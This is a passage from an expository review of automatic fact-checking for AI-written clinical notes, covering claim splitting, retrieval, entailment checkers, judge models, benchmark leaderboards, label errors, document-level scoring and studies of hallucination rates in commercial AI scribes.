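Patient records usually include tables, such as test results and prescriptions. For these, *DOSSIER* replaces the passage search with a database query. A language model translates the claim into the query, and the returned rows serve as evidence.

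Developers also have to choose how many passages to retrieve. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that runs a new search for every claim in a medical answer. Its developers settled on seven chunks per search as the best balance. Chung and colleagues retrieved up to 50 short statements for each claim, and their results were still improving when they ran out of computing capacity. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a chunk can contain several statements.

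If the search misses the relevant passage, the checker wrongly flags a supported claim as unsupported. This may have happened with the septic shock summary, which mentioned a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. The checker rejected the claim because none of the statements it had retrieved mentioned the disease. The model that wrote the summary may have invented the diagnosis, or the search may have missed it, and someone would have to read the record to find out. The aspirin line in the telephone note raises the same problem, because finding nothing is weak evidence unless the search was thorough.

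Giving the model the whole source removes this risk, and current models can take in hundreds of pages. But the model can still miss the relevant line, and processing a long record again for each claim takes a lot of compute.

An outdated passage causes the opposite error. Suppose a patient's record has a ten-year-old entry that says "allergic to aspirin" and a later letter from an allergy clinic that rules the allergy out. If the search returns only the old entry, the checker will accept the claim that the patient is allergic to aspirin, when the proper verdict is "contradicted". Clinicians often copy text from one note into the next, so an old error can appear many times and its correction only once.

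Ignoring old notes is not a good solution. Chung and colleagues got better results when they searched the patient's entire record than when they searched only the current hospital stay. Putting the retrieved statements in date order didn't help either, which suggests that the model made little use of the dates. A checker probably needs a separate step to find later entries on the same subject as each supporting passage.

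### VeriFact, a complete system

VeriFact, the system that Chung and colleagues built at Stanford, combines these steps. It takes two inputs, a text about a patient and the patient's record, and proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the text into chunks of up to about 100 words, starting a new chunk where the subject changes.
2. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, rewrites each chunk as claims with one subject, one relation and one object.
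3. The system processes every note in the record in the same way and stores the resulting statements in a database, along with the date and type of each note.
4. For each claim, it runs a word-based and an embedding search, reranks the results and keeps up to 50 statements.
5. The language model compares the claim with those statements, labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and gives a reason.
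6. The system reports the share of claims with each label and summarises the reasons.

The "not supported" label covers contradicted and partly supported claims, while "not addressed" means the record doesn't mention the matter. For the septic shock summary, the system labelled 27 of 30 claims as supported, two as not supported and one as not addressed.

To test VeriFact, Chung and colleagues used the records of 100 patients from a Boston hospital. Each patient had two summaries of the same hospital stay, one by a clinician and one by a language model. The team divided every summary both into sentences and into short claims, which produced 13,290 items. Three clinicians labelled each item. The majority label was used, and further clinicians settled three-way disagreements. The labelling took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per label. An automatic checker is attractive because,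 at that pace, one clinician would need over an hour to check a summary with 30 claims.

| Model-written summaries | Agreement between individual clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the final verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

These are VeriFact's best results in the 2025 preprint. The later journal version reportedly reached 93.2% with its best configuration. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) report in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, the public release of the data, that the journal version tested nine models as the judge.

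The preprint concludes that VeriFact probably checks facts better than the average clinician, but the comparison favours VeriFact. Clinicians were compared with each other individually, whereas VeriFact was compared with a majority verdict, which averages out individual mistakes. If two clinicians are each right 94% of the time and err independently, they will agree only about 89% of the time. The clinicians in the study may therefore have been right about 94% of the time on short claims, well above VeriFact's 88.8%. The same calculation for whole sentences gives about 92%, roughly level with VeriFact.

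Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how many errors a checker finds. Most claims in the model-written summaries were supported, so even a checker that accepted everything would agree with the clinicians most of the time. The clinicians disagreed most about the faulty claims. When at least one of them had labelled a short claim "not supported", their average agreement was only 34%. Some of that drop is inevitable, because selecting these claims excludes every claim that all the clinicians accepted. But after correcting for chance, agreement on these claims was close to zero, so there was no firm standard for measuring VeriFact's ability to find errors.

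When VeriFact checked whole sentences, it also retrieved sentences from the record, and 50 sentences contain more than twice as much information as 50 short claims. Its better result on sentences therefore doesn't show that splitting is a mistake. But splitting did cause some errors. One summary listed several tests, including an ultrasound scan of the heart, and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out, including an infection around the eye. When splitting this text, the model paired the wrong items and claimed that the heart scan had found no sign of the eye infection, which a heart scan can't detect.

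VeriFact did worse on summaries written by clinicians, agreeing with the final verdict on only about 79% of items even when "not supported" and "not addressed" counted as the same label. Those clinicians had talked to the patient and seen notes from other wards, so they included details missing from the record VeriFact searched. Chung and colleagues expect the same problem if a clinician edits a model's draft. A doctor who corrects the telephone note from memory may make it more accurate and still cause VeriFact to flag more claims, because it can't distinguish details the doctor remembers from details the model invented.

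## Deciding whether a passage supports a claim

After a system has split a text into claims and found passages for each, it has to decide whether the passages support the claim. Most checkers compute a score from a claim and some source text, and accept the claim if the score is above a threshold. The earliest checkers computed the score by counting the words that the claim and source shared, while the newest are language models or groups of them.

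### Methods from before large language models

Word overlap is the share of a claim's words that also appear in the source. It is quick and needs no training, but it ignores how the words fit together. If the doctor in the invented telephone call said "I'll arrange an ECG for today", the lines "ECG arranged for today" and "No ECG arranged for today" would get similar scores.

Checkers based on question answering compare meanings instead. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, reasoned that a faithful summary and its source should give similar answers to the same questions. Such a checker writes questions, answers each one from both texts and compares the answers. For the line "ECG performed today", it might write the question "When was the ECG performed?" The note gives the answer "today" but the call gives none, so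 the score falls. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, found that these checkers depend heavily on how well they write questions and detect when a text contains no answer.

Textual entailment models take two sentences and estimate the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. They worked badly on whole documents because their training data consisted mostly of single sentences. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, got much better results by comparing every sentence of the source with every sentence of the summary. In their example, the model gives these probabilities of entailment:

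| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The checker keeps the highest probability for each summary sentence, since one supporting sentence in the document is enough. No document sentence supports the third summary sentence, whose highest probability is 0.04. The score for the whole summary is the average of the three highest probabilities, 0.67. When the same model processed the whole document and summary together, it gave a probability of 0.91 and missed the error.

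The weakness of this method is that it never considers two source sentences together, so it can't recognise support that depends on combining them.

### Small models trained to check

In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) trained small models to combine information from several sentences. In one of their examples, an interview about airline delays, one speaker mentions the airlines' excuse that they can't control the weather or labour disputes, and another accepts the excuse for the weather but not for labour. A summary states that experts reject both excuses. A checker has to read the two speakers' remarks together to find the error.

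Realistic training examples were scarce, so they used GPT-4 to produce them:

1. A language model splits a human-written claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences and therefore supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again without one of the sentences. The claim is now unsupported, although most of its content is still there.

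Another procedure removes sentences from real documents. Together, the procedures produced about 14,000 examples, which the team combined with 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. The trained model takes a document and a claim and returns a score, and the claim counts as supported if the score is above 0.5. The best version was as accurate as GPT-4 at one four-hundredth of the cost, and it did not need sentences to be split into atomic claims first.

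Some of these models can read only a few hundred words at a time. They check each piece of a long document separately and accept the claim if any piece supports it. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) found that this method makes them more likely to reject claims that draw on parts of the document that are far apart.

The company Bespoke Labs later built a larger version, MiniCheck-7B, with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a model with only one billion parameters to write a short explanation before its verdict. It scored 78.1 on the standard benchmark, slightly above MiniCheck-7B's 77.4. A version that gave only the verdict scored 57.5.

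Written reasoning may matter less than this suggests. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model and found that it did equally well with and without written reasoning. ThinknCheck also had the advantage of training on claims from the benchmark's development set, whereas MiniCheck learned from synthetic examples and general entailment data.

### Judge models, decision models and panels

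A judge model is a general language model that receives the source, the claim and written instructions, and returns a verdict, often with reasons. It needs no special training, but its accuracy depends on the instructions. Seo and colleagues found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved almost every model they tested.

In 2026 several companies released *decision models*, which answer questions without writing text. The user supplies the claim, the source and a fixed list of answers, such as "supported" and "not supported". The model returns one of the answers and a probability.

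*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared a decision model called Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims. Checking 1,000 claims cost about $0.05 with Jev and $8.93 with Astra. Their balanced accuracy was almost identical, at 73.3% and 73.8%, which hid a difference in the errors they made. Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra only 14.1%, while Astra rejected more of the supported ones.

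They also tried using Jev's verdict when Jev's confidence was high and Astra's otherwise. This scored 74.1% at about a third of Astra's cost. But sending the same share of claims to Astra at random worked just as well, so Jev's confidence was not much help in deciding which claims to send.

Panels use several models to check the same claim. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a system that first runs two inexpensive decision models. Unless both confidently accept the claim, it also runs a general language model from a third company. Evidence against a claim counts only if two of the models agree on it. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the panel scored 80.0% and the general model alone scored 79.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The panel's clearer advantage is that it stores every answer, so a reviewer can trace how it reached a verdict.

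A panel can't correct mistakes that its members share. Jev and Astra were both wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, about three times as many as would be expected if their errors were independent. Human annotators may have mislabeled some of those claims.

### LLM-AggreFact and its leaderboard

Most of these scores come from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that Tang and colleagues assembled from ten existing datasets. The maintainers later added another, RAGTruth, according to its *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. The test set now has 29,320 claims, each with a document and a human label of supported or unsupported. The claims include sentences from summaries of news, interviews and meetings, from answers to search queries, and from Wikipedia articles.

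The benchmark uses balanced accuracy, which for each dataset is

balanced accuracy = ½ × (supported claims accepted ÷ all supported claims + unsupported claims flagged ÷ all unsupported claims)

The final score is the plain average of the eleven results.

| System | Developer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GauntletScore | Genstrata | 79.51 |
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 79.45 |
| ThinknCheck-Science | University of Pennsylvania | 79.2 |
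| Clef | Cloudflare | 79.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 78.7 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | 78.7 |
| ThinknCheck | University of Pennsylvania | 78.1 |
| MiniCheck-7B | Bespoke Labs | 77.4 |

All the developers except the University of Pennsylvania are companies with products to promote. Bespoke Labs, for example, uses the 77.4 to advertise its model in *Bespoke MiniCheck*. Hobbs and Hinson own shares in Genstrata, which sells GauntletScore, but they have published the tool's verdict on every test claim so that others can recalculate the score.

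The order of the top models means little, because the 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore runs from 78.5 to 80.5, which includes most of the scores in the table. Each dataset also counts equally in the average, so a set of CNN news summaries with only 57 unsupported claims has the same weight as RAGTruth with its 16,371 claims. If GauntletScore had missed one more of those 57, its average would have fallen by 0.08 points, which is more than its lead over nimble-v4-max.

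### Whether human labels limit the scores

The best score has risen by only about two points since MiniCheck-7B in 2024, although language models have improved greatly. One possible reason is that some of the human labels are wrong, so a checker loses marks for correctly disagreeing with them.

Seo and colleagues looked for faulty labels among 1,749 claims from the LLM-AggreFact datasets and three others. Four language models checked every claim. Two people then reviewed each of the 344 claims on which a model had disagreed with the label and given reasons that other models rated as sound. They found that 117 of the 1,749 claims (6.7%) had wrong labels and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. Judging one of the ambiguous claims required outside knowledge that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United.

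Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous claims changed the results considerably. The scores here are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims:

| Checker | Original labels | Cleaned labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 |

The faulty labels had hidden a real difference between MiniCheck-7B and o1. With worked examples in its prompt, o1 reached 88.7.

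This method somewhat favours the models. People reviewed a label only if a model had disagreed with it, so every correction brought the label closer to a model's answer. If the models made the same mistake as the label, nobody reviewed it. Seo and colleagues also warn that the combined 16% rate of faulty or ambiguous claims doesn't apply to the full datasets, because they filtered and rebalanced their sample.

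The labels probably explain much of the ceiling, but not all of it. Even on the cleaned data, o1 scored only 75.1 on a group of claims that required complex reasoning. Current models would probably do better.

Labelling errors may affect scores most on ExpertQA, a dataset of answers to experts' questions. The leading systems score only about 60% on it, not far above guessing. In the relabelling study's sample from ExpertQA, the number of unsupported claims fell from 50 to 29 after cleaning. If the full dataset is similar, some of the unsupported claims that checkers seem to miss are mislabelled.

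The leaderboard is therefore a poor basis for choosing between the best checkers. Godbole and Jia advise users to first compare a checker's verdicts with human judgements on their own kind of text. For a hospital or law firm, a few hundred carefully labelled claims from its own documents would be more informative than a one-point difference on LLM-AggreFact.

### How many flags are real errors

Balanced accuracy gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, but the great majority of claims in most professional text are supported. False alarms are therefore much more common than a reader would expect from the score.

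The two decision models in GauntletScore each accepted about 89% of the supported claims in LLM-AggreFact and flagged about 67% of the unsupported ones. Suppose a professional uses a checker with these rates on 1,000 claims, of which 30 are unsupported. It would flag about 20 of the unsupported claims and miss the other 10. It would also flag 11% of the 970 supported claims, or about 107, so only about one in six flagged claims would be unsupported.

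The proportion depends on how many errors the text contains:

| Unsupported claims per 1,000 | Real errors flagged | Sound claims flagged | Errors missed | Share of flags that are real errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 7 | 109 | 3 | 6% |
| 30 | 20 | 107 | 10 | 16% |
| 120 | 80 | 97 | 40 | 45% |

The rate in the last row is close to the one an automatic detector reported for hospital summaries at Mount Sinai. As models make fewer errors, a larger share of the flags from a checker with the same accuracy will be false alarms.

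Such a checker can still save a lot of time. At the pace of the clinicians who labelled the VeriFact data, checking all 1,000 claims would take about 40 hours. Checking only the 127 flagged claims would take about five hours and could find two-thirds of the errors. But a busy professional who finds nothing wrong with five out of six flagged claims may start dismissing flags without looking. The 873 unflagged claims would still contain 10 errors, which would reach any reader who doesn't have the source. These checkers also miss omissions, because they examine only what the text contains.

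A system with a higher benchmark score can also raise more false alarms. GauntletScore as a whole accepts 81.9% of supported claims and flags 77.2% of unsupported ones. In the example with 30 errors, it would catch 23 instead of 20 but would flag about 176 supported claims instead of 107. Whether catching three more errors justifies 69 more false alarms depends on how much harm an error could do.

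The averages also hide large differences between kinds of text. LLM-AggreFact's summaries of interviews are probably its closest match to notes of a consultation, and on these one of the decision models accepted 98% of the supported claims but flagged only 47% of the unsupported ones. In the same example, it would raise just 22 false alarms but miss 16 of the 30 errors, and most of its 36 flags would still be wrong. A doctor might welcome this checker anyway because it raises so few false alarms.

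Another option is to use a checker to decide which claims a person can skip. Hobbs and Hinson found that when both decision models confidently accepted a claim, they were right 98.7% of the time. Such claims made up only 20% of the total, so a person or a stronger model would still have to check the rest.

### Where checkers fail

**Shared wording.** Godbole and Jia tested five checkers, including GPT-4 Turbo and three versions of MiniCheck. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely copied the source's wording. They also tended to reject heavily paraphrased claims that the source supported. A checker might therefore accept a clinical note that copies a sentence but changes the dose, and reject one that says "chest tightness" where the patient said "a belt round my ribs".

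Word overlap can still work surprisingly well as a checker. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) studied short hotel highlights that a model had written from longer descriptions. They measured how closely each checker's scores correlated with the share of people who saw an error in a highlight, with 1 being perfect agreement. Word overlap reached 0.63, compared with 0.67 for a recent entailment model and only 0.08 for an older one.

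They also asked language models to mark the errors in the highlights. GPT-4o marked far too many and o3-mini far too few. Asking the models to be more lenient made them mark more.

Word overlap probably did well largely because of the material. A highlight that invents a river view contains words that are missing from the hotel's description, so counting words exposes it. The evidence on language models is weaker, because the human markings were poor. Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed the attention checks, and experts found no error in just over half of a sample of marked passages. The study shows that a sophisticated checker can fail on an unfamiliar kind of text, but not that counting words would be enough for a clinical note.

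A model may accept a claim because it learned the fact in training, even if the source doesn't support it. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by asking a model for its verdict on a claim and the sentences it had relied on. The team then deleted those sentences and asked again, up to four times. A model that depended on the evidence should have switched to "not enough information".

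They measured the change after the first deletion as

immediate sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after deletion ÷ accuracy before deletion)

A perfect checker would score about 100%. On FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o-mini scored 54.9% and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.8%. A version of Llama trained on FEVER in the usual way judged 96% of claims correctly but had a sensitivity of only 10.8%.

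Some of this persistence is justified, because the remaining sentences may also support the claim. But GPT-4o-mini still had 22% of its original accuracy after four rounds of deletions. The trained model's failure is less surprising, since its training included no examples where "not enough information" was the right answer. When the team trained it on each claim both with and without the evidence, its sensitivity rose to 99.1% and its accuracy stayed at about 96%.

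Wikipedia is an extreme case because models are trained on so much of it. No model has memorised a private telephone call, but a checker might still accept an invented line because it describes what doctors usually do. A scribe can invent the line for the same reason.

**Numbers and negation.** Checking a number sometimes requires arithmetic. For example, a record might list 500 mg of a drug three times a day, and a summary might give the daily total as 1.5 g. Rao and colleagues turned school arithmetic problems into 2,634 claims that require such calculations. MiniCheck-7B judged 51.3% of them correctly and ThinknCheck 52.2%, when guessing would give 50%. ThinknCheck-Science, which had extra training on scientific and arithmetic claims, reached 61.0%. Large language models can do these calculations easily, so this is mainly a weakness of small checkers.

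A simple rule for comparing numbers can cause errors. In the benchmark test, GauntletScore's rule caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones. Strict comparison is unreliable because the same quantity can be rounded or written in different ways.

Negation is difficult because one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In the NHS example, a scribe dropped "null" from "null demyelination", but almost everything else in the sentence still matched. About a third of ThinknCheck's errors on scientific claims involved negation or time.

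Evidence on how well fact-checking models handle specialist language is contradictory. Rao and colleagues report that MiniCheck-7B scored 50.0% on SciFact, a set of claims about research papers, which is no better than guessing. Seo and colleagues report a score of 89.8 for the same model on SciFact claims with cleaned labels. The two teams used different samples and measures, but the gap is so large that a difference in how they ran the model seems a more probable explanation. The more basic problem for professional use is that no dataset in LLM-AggreFact consists of clinical notes or court records.

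**Leniency towards similar models.** Do Rosario and Atef list a preference for a model's own writing among the known faults of judge models. Godbole and Jia found a possible example on one set of news summaries, where GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the room for improvement by 7.3 percentage points for small models but by only 0.8 points for larger ones, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This could be leniency towards models related to it, or the larger models' writing may be easier to check. It would still be sensible to choose a checker from a different developer than the model that wrote the draft, because closely related models are more likely to accept the same invented detail.

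## Turning verdicts on single claims into a judgement of the whole document

A checker gives a verdict on each claim, but the clinician signing a note has to approve or reject all of it, and a hospital choosing an AI scribe wants one figure for thousands of notes. Both need a rule for combining the verdicts.

Under the *strict rule*, a document fails if even one claim is unsupported. The *average* is the share of supported claims, as in FActScore. A *severity-weighted* score deducts more for errors that could do more harm. Let v be 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one, and let w measure how much harm an error in that claim could do. For a document with n claims:

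- strict score = the smallest v
- average = the sum of all v ÷ n
- severity penalty = the sum of w × (1 − v)

Suppose two scribes each turn the invented telephone call into a note with 20 claims. Note A has one unsupported claim, "Allergic to aspirin". Note B has three, all harmless: the patient works in an office, rang during a lunch break and thanked the doctor. An error that could change treatment has a weight of 10, and any other error has a weight of 1.

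| Rule | Note A | Note B | Better note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | Fails | Fails | Neither |
| Average | 95% | 85% | A |
| Severity penalty | 10 | 3 | B |

The severity penalty gives the sensible answer here, since a hospital doctor might withhold aspirin because of Note A, and nobody would act on the extra details in Note B. But the result depends on the weights. If the aspirin error had a weight of 2, Note A would rank higher, and nothing in the call determines the right weight.

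The strict rule and the average can also rank two products in opposite orders. Suppose two products each write ten notes of 20 claims. The first makes one error in every note, so its average is 95% but all ten notes fail. The second writes eight perfect notes and makes ten errors in each of the other two, so its average is 90% but eight notes pass.

### How length affects the strict rule

The largest hand-checked sample of notes written by language models comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They all worked for Tortus AI, which develops note-writing software. They recruited 50 doctors to compare 450 notes, sentence by sentence, with consultation transcripts. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained something the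 transcript did not support. The doctors labelled 84 of these "major", meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

A rate of 1.47% sounds low, but a note has many sentences. If each sentence has the same chance p of being wrong, and errors are independent, then

chance of at least one error in n sentences = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 20-sentence note, this is 1 − 0.9853²⁰, or about 26%.

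| Sentences in the note | At least one error | At least one major error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 14% | 6% |
| 20 | 26% | 12% |
| 50 | 52% | 28% |
| 100 | 77% | 48% |

The strict rule therefore penalises long documents, and a developer could improve a product's pass rate just by shortening its notes. For a 20-sentence note to have only a 1% risk of containing an error, the model could make an error in no more than about one sentence in 2,000.

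One cause can produce several errors, so errors are not independent. If a scribe transcribes a name incorrectly, it may repeat the wrong name throughout the note. If it treats a telephone call as an in-person visit, it may invent several examination findings. When errors cluster like this, fewer notes contain an error than the formula predicts, but the affected notes contain more errors each.

The instructions to the model also matter. Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments, each with 25 notes. In one, the model was told to list the facts in the transcript before writing the note, which led to 54 errors, or 28% of the errors in all the experiments. Another set of instructions led to only three. In another experiment, clinicians wrote the notes themselves. The 1.47% is an average over all 18 experiments, so it isn't the error rate of any one system.

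### How people judge a whole summary

Many benchmarks have only one human label for each summary, "faithful" or "unfaithful". Researchers usually assume that the annotators applied the strict rule. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people often accept a summary if most of it is right. In their example, one of a summary's three sentences is wrong. The strict score is 0 and the average is 0.67, but a person may well call the summary faithful.

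They had five small judge models label every sentence in four benchmarks. They then calculated whether the human labels correlated better with the strict score or with the average. The correlations in this table are for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B:

| Benchmark | Correlation with strict score | Correlation with average | Judges for which the average fitted better | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as errors |
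| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The judges' own mistakes could produce the same pattern, because one false flag reduces the strict score to 0 but barely changes the average. Zhang and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge had to be to rule this out, then checked 492 sentences by hand and found that all five judges were accurate enough.

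The last two columns are easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which every judge had flagged at least one sentence. An annotator then checked the sentences that all five judges had flagged in up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark, and found that 61 of the 78 were real errors.

The evidence for averaging is strong on two benchmarks and weak on the other two. A simulation suggested that the gap between the correlations could be as small as 0.03 on AggreFact-CNN even if 60% of the labels followed an averaging rule. A small gap therefore doesn't show that the labels are sound, but it isn't evidence of averaging either. Some of the errors in HaluEval were stray text from web pages, which annotators may have ignored. The study also can't distinguish annotators who noticed an error and let it pass from those who missed it.

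Developers can't assume that a "faithful" label means every sentence is supported. Developers often rank checkers by their agreement with such labels, so a checker that misses a single unsupported sentence may score higher than one that catches it. Labelling each sentence separately helps, but Zhang and colleagues found that people also accepted some sentences that contained an unsupported detail.

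### A census of three AI scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed count of errors by commercial scribes in *One note in three*. They work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, but they didn't use its products in the study. They ran the same 142 consultations through three scribes, A, B and C. In 57 of the consultations, British doctors talked to actors playing patients. Another 45 were simulated American appointments, and the team wrote the other 40. Scribe A wrote two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes.

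The count had three stages:

1. Claude Opus 5 read every note 12 times. In 11 of the readings it looked for one particular kind of error, and in the twelfth for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep.
2. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 separately reviewed each of the 5,898 with the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to reject a proposed error if they could reasonably defend the note.
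3. If the two models disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

The panel upheld 618 errors, about one in ten of those it reviewed. They affected 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The largest groups were:

| Kind of error | Upheld | Estimated distinct errors | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allergies and medication | 111 | 47 | Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine |
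| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 32 | A doctor suggested gastroenteritis, but the note gave only the advice |
| Invented date | 44 | 20 | "Yesterday" became 9 August 2026 |
| Examination that never happened | 42 | 13 | A note of a telephone call described a rash under "physical examination" |

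The census includes real examples of both kinds of error in the invented telephone note. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but Scribe B recorded an allergy to aspirin. In another, the doctor still had to arrange an ECG, but Scribe C recorded it as done.

There were fewer than 618 distinct errors because different readings often found the same one. Fox and colleagues used a model to group the duplicates and estimated about 265 distinct errors, or 0.47 per note. If these were scattered at random, about 37% of notes would contain at least one. The actual figure was 31.3%, so on this estimate errors clustered only modestly. A cruder grouping method gave 352 to 529 distinct errors, which would mean much stronger clustering.

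None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which in a hospital would usually supply the patient's name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of notes still contained an error. The rate could differ for scribes connected to a record, because a record might also prevent other errors or introduce new ones.

The rates for the individual products were 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%, but these aren't a fair ranking of the products because Scribe A received written transcripts while the other two received recordings. Errors appeared in 43.4% of notes from the British recordings and 17% of notes from the consultations the team had written, so the overall figure also depends on the mix of consultations.

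Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing what the panel had decided. Fox, a physician and the study's lead author, agreed with 20 of 21 upheld errors, and a clinician with no other involvement in the study agreed with all 12 in a different sample. This suggests that most upheld errors are real. However, the clinicians also judged as real all 13 proposed errors in their samples that the panel had rated important but rejected. They accepted 45 of 46 items in total, so the panel may have rejected many real errors, or the clinicians may have tended to accept whatever they were shown.

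The clinicians also graded the severity of the errors. Their grades matched the automatic ones in 25 of 32 cases and never differed by more than one grade. Where they differed, the physician author's grade was always higher and the independent clinician's always lower. Under a severity-weighted rule, a note's score could depend on who graded it.

### Changing only the review instruction

Fox and colleagues then tested how much their result depended on the instructions they gave the reviewing models. They had Claude Opus 5 re-review 1,295 proposed errors from 115 of the notes, with the same evidence and settings. They had originally told the model to reject anything that was a normal convention, a justified inference or clinically unimportant, and added, "Default to REFUTED if you are uncertain." This time they asked whether a reasonable reviewer would want the error corrected before signing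 the note, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice".

| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, original instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, original instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, original instruction | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, new instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

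The new instruction raised the share of proposed errors upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. The share of notes with an error rose from just over a quarter to nearly all. Every error that the full panel had upheld was upheld again, along with 889 more. Results also differed between models, with GPT-5.5 finding errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 under the original instruction.

The two instructions set different standards, so neither gives the "true" rate. The original is to judge whether an error is beyond reasonable dispute, and the new one is to judge whether the note could be better. The panel upheld 4.3% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, but Claude Opus 5 upheld 88.5% of them under the new instruction. A signer might want to fix the heading, but a regulator counting dangerous errors would probably ignore it.

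The 79.0% figure warrants some caution because Claude Opus 5 had proposed the errors it was reviewing, and they had already passed its importance filter. It may have been biased towards confirming them, although it was the stricter of the two models under the original instruction. These points don't undermine the main result, because the model and the proposed errors were the same under both instructions.

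### Whether a reasonable inference is an error

Much of the disagreement over strictness concerns what a clinician could infer from a consultation. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), who work for the clinical documentation software company Augnito, argue that checkers are too literal. They used a language model to write notes from 100 transcripts and compared two judges. The first marked everything the transcript didn't explicitly state as a hallucination, and found an average hallucination rate of 35.2%. The second accepted any inference a trained clinician might reasonably make, and found a rate of 9.1%. Human annotators found 10.4%.

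Some of the first judge's flags were mistakes. It rejected "postprandial pain" when the patient had described pain after eating, and "lisinopril" when the patient had used the brand name Zestril. Inferences are harder to judge. In one transcript, the doctor ordered a test for the bacteria that can cause ulcers but never named a diagnosis, and the note listed peptic ulcer disease. Vachhani and colleagues point out that doctors routinely record working diagnoses. Penalising a model for including them could lead it to write notes that are faithful to the transcript but clinically useless.

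But a reader without the source can't tell the doctor's diagnosis from the software's. The same note described the patient as "in no acute distress". The second judge accepted this as standard wording for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript includes no vital signs. The judge also accepted a possible specialist referral that nobody had mentioned.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the fall came from accepting inferences, because the second judge also had a medical knowledge base and a new step-by-step procedure. Its average was close to the human average, but two averages can match even if the judges flag different claims. To show that the second judge still catches real errors, Vachhani and colleagues list two that both judges flagged, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides. Neither error appears in the sample note they printed. That note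 gives the patient's age as 54 and a "15 pack-year" smoking history, and the transcript supports neither. The patient had smoked for 15 years but never said how much.

Clinicians don't agree on a standard either. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine. Their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reporting inferences separately is probably most useful, because a buyer could then see one rate for claims that contradict the source or have no basis in it, and another for claims that need a clinician's judgement.

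### Comparing scribes with physicians

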